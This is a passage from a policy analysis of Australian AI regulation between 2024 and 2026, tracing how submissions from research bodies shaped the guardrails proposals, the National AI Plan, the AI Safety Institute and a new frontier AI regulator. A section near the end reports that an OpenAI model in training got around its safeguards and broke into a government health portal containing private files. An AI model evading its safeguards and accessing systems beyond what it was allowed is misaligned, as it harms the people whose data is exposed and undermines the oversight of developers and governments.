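The government noted that respondents had suggested banning behavioural manipulation, social scoring and large-scale real-time facial recognition, but it did not commit to any of these bans. Its plans covered "legitimate" high-risk uses, and it did not say which uses were illegitimate.

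Many respondents had asked for an expert advisory body. The government created a temporary one and said it might consider a permanent one later. The news site FST reported that the group had 12 members, first met on 2 February 2024 and had a term ending on 30 June.

Under the heading of capability, the government cited $75.7 million from the 2023–24 budget. Husic had already pointed to about $41 million of this in June 2023, which was for the National AI Centre and smaller firms. The other $34.5 million was for graduate training. The government had budgeted all of this money before the consultation, so none of it was a response to the submissions.

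The graduate programmes were relevant to the Academy of Science's concern about skills. But the government's list of actions contains no commitment on supercomputers, a strategy for AI in science, or open science. The closest the government came to a new promise was saying it would consider the need for an "AI Investment Plan".

### Who influenced the response

The Australian Academy of Science was pleased that the government had "built on the advice of the research sector". It also welcomed a focus on avoiding undue burdens for "the research and development (R&D) sector, the community and regulators". The Academy had changed the government's phrase, which was "businesses, the community and regulators". Research Professional News' *Australia will strengthen law for “high-risk” applications of artificial intelligence* then quoted the Academy's version.

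Universities and public laboratories do much of Australia's research and are not businesses, so a promise to limit burdens on businesses does not clarify a university hospital's duties when it tests a diagnostic tool on patients. In October 2024 the Academy wrote that the guardrails must avoid such burdens on research and development.

ATSE said that the government had taken up its ideas on expert testing and public reporting, but the government's proposals only loosely resembled them. ATSE had wanted ethics experts and representatives of affected people to check how firms rated their systems, whereas the government suggested that independent experts might test the systems. ATSE had also wanted continual reports of a system's results across all its decisions. The government's examples were public reports on a system's capabilities, limitations and training data. A company could publish all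 of these for its hiring software without revealing a bias against one group of applicants.

The influence of ADM+S, the research centre on automated decision-making, is better documented than the Academy's. The government credited the centre's submission as a source for a diagram of the harms that can arise at each stage of an AI system's development. Campbell (2024) noted in *ADM+S research cited in Australian Government's Interim Response* that the government also cited the 2023 generative AI report. The Academy of Science had contributed expertise to that report, so its most traceable influence on the response may come from advice it gave before the consultation opened.

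Other passages resemble particular submissions without naming them. The government listed a "menu" of risk-management options as a possible benefit of a risk-based approach, and the Actuaries Institute had proposed a menu of controls. The government also recorded the objection that sorting risks into categories is "reductive", which was close to Gradient's view. These passages suggest that officials read the submissions carefully, though several of the 500 respondents may have made the same points, and recording an argument does not show that officials were persuaded by it.

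Some researchers also sat on the temporary expert group, where they could advise directly on the guardrails while officials were still drafting them. They included Kimberlee Weatherall, who had worked on both the ADM+S and Gradient submissions; Bill Simpson Young, Gradient's chief executive; and Toby Walsh, a fellow of both the Academy of Science and ATSE.

### The guardrails proposal of September 2024

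In September 2024 the government released a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, along with the voluntary safety standard. The Australian Academy of Science later summarised the paper's three legal options:

1. Add the guardrails to existing laws, sector by sector, where they are needed.
2. Pass a framework law that adapts existing laws across the economy.
3. Pass a new AI Act that applies across the whole economy.

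Under the first option, Parliament might, for example, write testing duties for hiring software into workplace or discrimination law. Under the second, it would define the duties once and then amend those laws to apply them. An AI Act would impose the duties directly, whatever the employer's sector.

The Academy's first reaction to the paper was enthusiastic. In its statement, its president, Chennupati Jagadish, called the proposals, "including to introduce an Australian AI Act", a major step in the right direction. The Act was only one of the options, and the government had not chosen it, but in July 2026 the Academy was still describing an economy-wide Act as "the Government's proposal".

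In its full submission of 4 October 2024, the Australian Academy of Science (2024) chose the AI Act, mainly because developers would face the same rules in every sector. It also thought an independent AI regulator would help keep the rules consistent and distinguish between sectors where needed. It asked for the guardrails to include explainability, meaning that users can understand how a tool reaches its results, among the key principles. It also wanted them to describe the possible harms more broadly, because a list based on current AI would soon be out of date.

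The Academy conceded that an Act would take longer than the other options, and called this "a substantial risk" because the guardrails were urgent. It did not propose a way to reduce this risk, such as putting duties into existing health or workplace law first and passing a general Act later. Because the Academy urged speed but preferred the slowest option, ministers could agree with it and still do nothing for some time.

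Late in 2024 the government also announced a national AI capability plan, due towards the end of 2025. One aim, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, was to identify where Australia needed "sovereign capability or infrastructure". This was close to the Academy's language, though the aim did not itself commit any funding.

### The National AI Plan of December 2025

The guardrails did not become law. Ed Husic, who had proposed them, left the industry portfolio in May 2025. In August, according to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, the Productivity Commission advised against mandatory guardrails. The National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025, did not include them.

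The new industry minister, Tim Ayres, said the plan was about "capturing the economic opportunities of AI", sharing the benefits and keeping Australians safe, according to AAP's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. The government explained its legal reasoning more fully in March 2026, when it replied to a Senate inquiry into AI adoption. It wrote that Australia had "strong protections in place to address many risks" and that established laws would remain the foundation, citing laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and workplace safety, among others (Australian Government, 2026).

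All of those laws already existed in January 2024, when the government found that the law probably did not do enough to prevent harm. Since then, an August 2024 amendment had made clear that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers images made with AI. The government had also promised a "digital duty of care", which would make technology companies design safer products, but had not yet legislated it. These measures deal with serious harms, but most of them have nothing to do with software that rates job applicants. On that subject, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on regulation, said the government was considering reforms to tackle algorithmic bias.

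Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025) disagreed about the change of course. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, thought it almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, thought building on existing law would help avoid gaps and overlaps. But Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney argued that Australia had already tried this with digital platforms, and that existing laws had failed to protect sectors such as the news media.

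Koskie has the better argument on prevention. Defining AI is difficult, but the government could have avoided much of that difficulty by listing high-risk uses, as the EU does. A rule covering any software used to rank job applicants would apply whether or not the software counts as AI.

The Academy's reaction was mostly about computing. Jagadish welcomed a new "AI Accelerator" round of grants for partnerships between researchers and businesses, but said the plan had concrete actions on advanced computing "only" for data centres. The government was still mapping Australia's computing power, and Jagadish wanted it to turn that work into a ten-year strategy and investment plan. Sue Keay, who directs the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, was blunter, complaining that the gaps had been obvious for years.

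Jagadish's comment did not mention the guardrails, which the Academy had called urgent 14 months earlier. The Academy's discussion paper on AI regulation, part of a series scheduled for the following week, still described the government as considering new legislation for them. The Academy may have finished the paper before it saw the plan. Neither document objected to the government dropping the Academy's main regulatory request.

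### The AI Safety Institute

The government created a standing source of technical advice, the AI Safety Institute, and gave it $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute tests frontier models and helps ministers and regulators keep the law up to date. It is close to the central expert body that Gradient and the actuaries asked for in 2023.

According to the Attorney-General's Department, by mid-2026 the institute had begun safety testing, started research with CSIRO on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), and finished a project with Gradient on the risks of many AI systems interacting. The government said in March that the institute "will not be a regulator", so the ADM+S researchers' earlier concern about purely advisory bodies applies to it.

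The government was also far from the Academy's position on computing. The institute's initial funding averages about $7.5 million a year, while the Academy's $2 billion request of June 2025 came to as much as $200 million a year. In its March 2026 reply, the government described high-performance computing as a strength that Australia could use for scientific discovery, but announced no new national machine. It was more specific about commercial data centres, which had attracted US$6.7 billion of investment in Australia in 2024. These centres may rent capacity to scientists, but their owners decide who gets it and at what price.

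The government made little more progress on open science. It was exploring ways to make valuable datasets available for pilot AI projects, which would meet part of the Academy's later request about data. It also ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have let developers train models on protected works without a licence. Australian developers would therefore still need permission to train on most paywalled papers. Publishing the research openly, as the Academy preferred, was still possible, but the government had not adopted a strategy for it.

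### The Office of AI and the loss of US models

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI within the prime minister's department and a set of mandatory AI standards. The government expected to legislate the standards early in 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*. They would mainly govern large data centres, with rules on energy and water, and protect the copyright of Australian creators, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. They were quite different from the 2024 guardrails, which would have applied to organisations using AI in high-risk settings.

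Albanese said Australia would be the first country to bring AI issues into a single national framework. Researchers at ADM+S called this overstated because the EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024.

The Academy said the announcement reflected the coordinated approach it had "consistently called for", but that coordination was not enough. In *To make AI work for Australia's interests*, the Academy's new president, Sam Berkovic, said Australia "cannot escape needing to invest in sovereign capability". The Academy repeated its calls for computing and skills, and asked for more spending on research and development, which it said had been declining for over a decade.

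In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls that restricted the most advanced AI models to US nationals, and Australian researchers and companies lost access. The Academy, which had warned about this kind of danger, said, "That's what happens when you're at the mercy of others."

The US Commerce Department forced the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Academy issued its statement two weeks later and did not mention that the models had returned. Still, the 19-day interruption shows that a foreign government can cut off access at short notice, and another interruption could last longer.

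The episode is weaker evidence for the Academy's remedy, which was for Australia to build specialised models to fight bushfires, improve health and protect the Great Barrier Reef. No foreign government could switch off such models if they ran on Australian machines, but they would not replace a leading general-purpose model for a researcher who uses one to write code or analyse papers. A cheaper precaution would be to keep copies of openly released foreign models. These are less capable than the best American ones, but nobody can withdraw a copy once an Australian laboratory has it. The laboratory would need enough computing power to run it, which also gives some support to the Academy's case for public machines, though not necessarily for an exascale one.

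Others made similar arguments in the following months. In September, International Business Times' *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (2026) reported that technology policy experts saw Australia's limited spending on supercomputers and its reliance on foreign cloud companies as a national security risk. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026) reported that in October local technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee the government should build domestic capability "from the ground up". They wanted it to buy from Australian firms even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. The companies would benefit from such a policy, and it would not by itself give scientists more computing time.

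### A regulator for frontier companies

A security breach moved the government back towards binding rules. In June 2026 an OpenAI model still in training got around its safeguards and broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics, including a section with private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general email inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government then commissioned a rapid review.

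On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. Companies that offer frontier models in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of them, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly. The regulator could impose significant penalties, and the review had also asked the government to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Lexie White adds in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would have to carry out risk assessments and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

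Some of this resembles what research bodies had asked for in 2023. Gradient had wanted the government to regulate the development of frontier models, and ATSE had wanted rules to cover systems before release. The breach strengthened the case for both proposals, because the model caused the damage during training, before it was on the market. The draft three-tier scheme, which rated AI mainly by its intended use, would have been poorly suited to such a case. But the Associated Press reported in The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) that the government presented the regulator as a response to the breach. The 2023 submissions may have made the idea familiar to officials, but the government had had them for three years without passing such a law.

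The Academy had also supported an independent regulator in October 2024, as part of an Act covering the whole economy. The November plan is much narrower and applies only to frontier AI companies, so an employer that uses biased software to reject job applicants would still be subject only to existing laws.
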